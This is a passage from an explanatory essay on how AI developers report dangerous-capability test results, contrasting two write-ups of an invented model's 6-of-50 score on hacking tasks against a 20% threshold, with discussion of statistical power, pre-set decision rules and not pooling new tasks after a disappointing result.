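### One result, written twice

Return to the invented model that completed 6 of 50 hacking tasks, with a policy threshold of 20%. To satisfy a bare list of statistics, the developer could write:

> The model completed 6 of 50 tasks (12%; 95% confidence interval 6% to 24%). This is not significantly above the 20% threshold. The test had 43% power to detect a true rate of 30%. Two reviewers confirmed all 50 scores.

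Everything in it is correct, but a hurried reader will conclude that the model is below the threshold. A specialist who knows what 43% power means would notice that the test would probably miss a rate of 30%.

Now suppose the developer had to fix its rule in advance, prove that the rate was below 20%, and have an auditor check its assumptions. If it had allowed itself a 5% chance of wrongly passing a model at the threshold, the most completions it could accept in 50 tasks would be 5. It might then write:

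> This test does not show that the model is below our 20% threshold, so we are adding the stronger safeguards. We decided before testing that we would accept at most 5 completions out of 50, and the model completed 6. Its true rate on similar tasks could plausibly be from 6% to 24%. A skilled attacker might do better, because our auditor found that the model was still improving when it reached our token limit. We will run one more test, with a higher limit and 200 new tasks, and will reconsider the safeguards if the model completes 30 or fewer.

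The second version omits the power figure but gives the reader the decision, the reason for it and the result that would change it. With 200 tasks, a safe model whose true rate at the higher limit is 12% will also pass about nine times out of ten. The developer has to count the new tasks separately, because adding them to the first 50 after seeing a disappointing result would be another way of choosing when to stop based on the data.

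A regulator could cheaply test both versions on officials, executives and journalists before writing either into a rule, using results from this model and from one that clearly passed.
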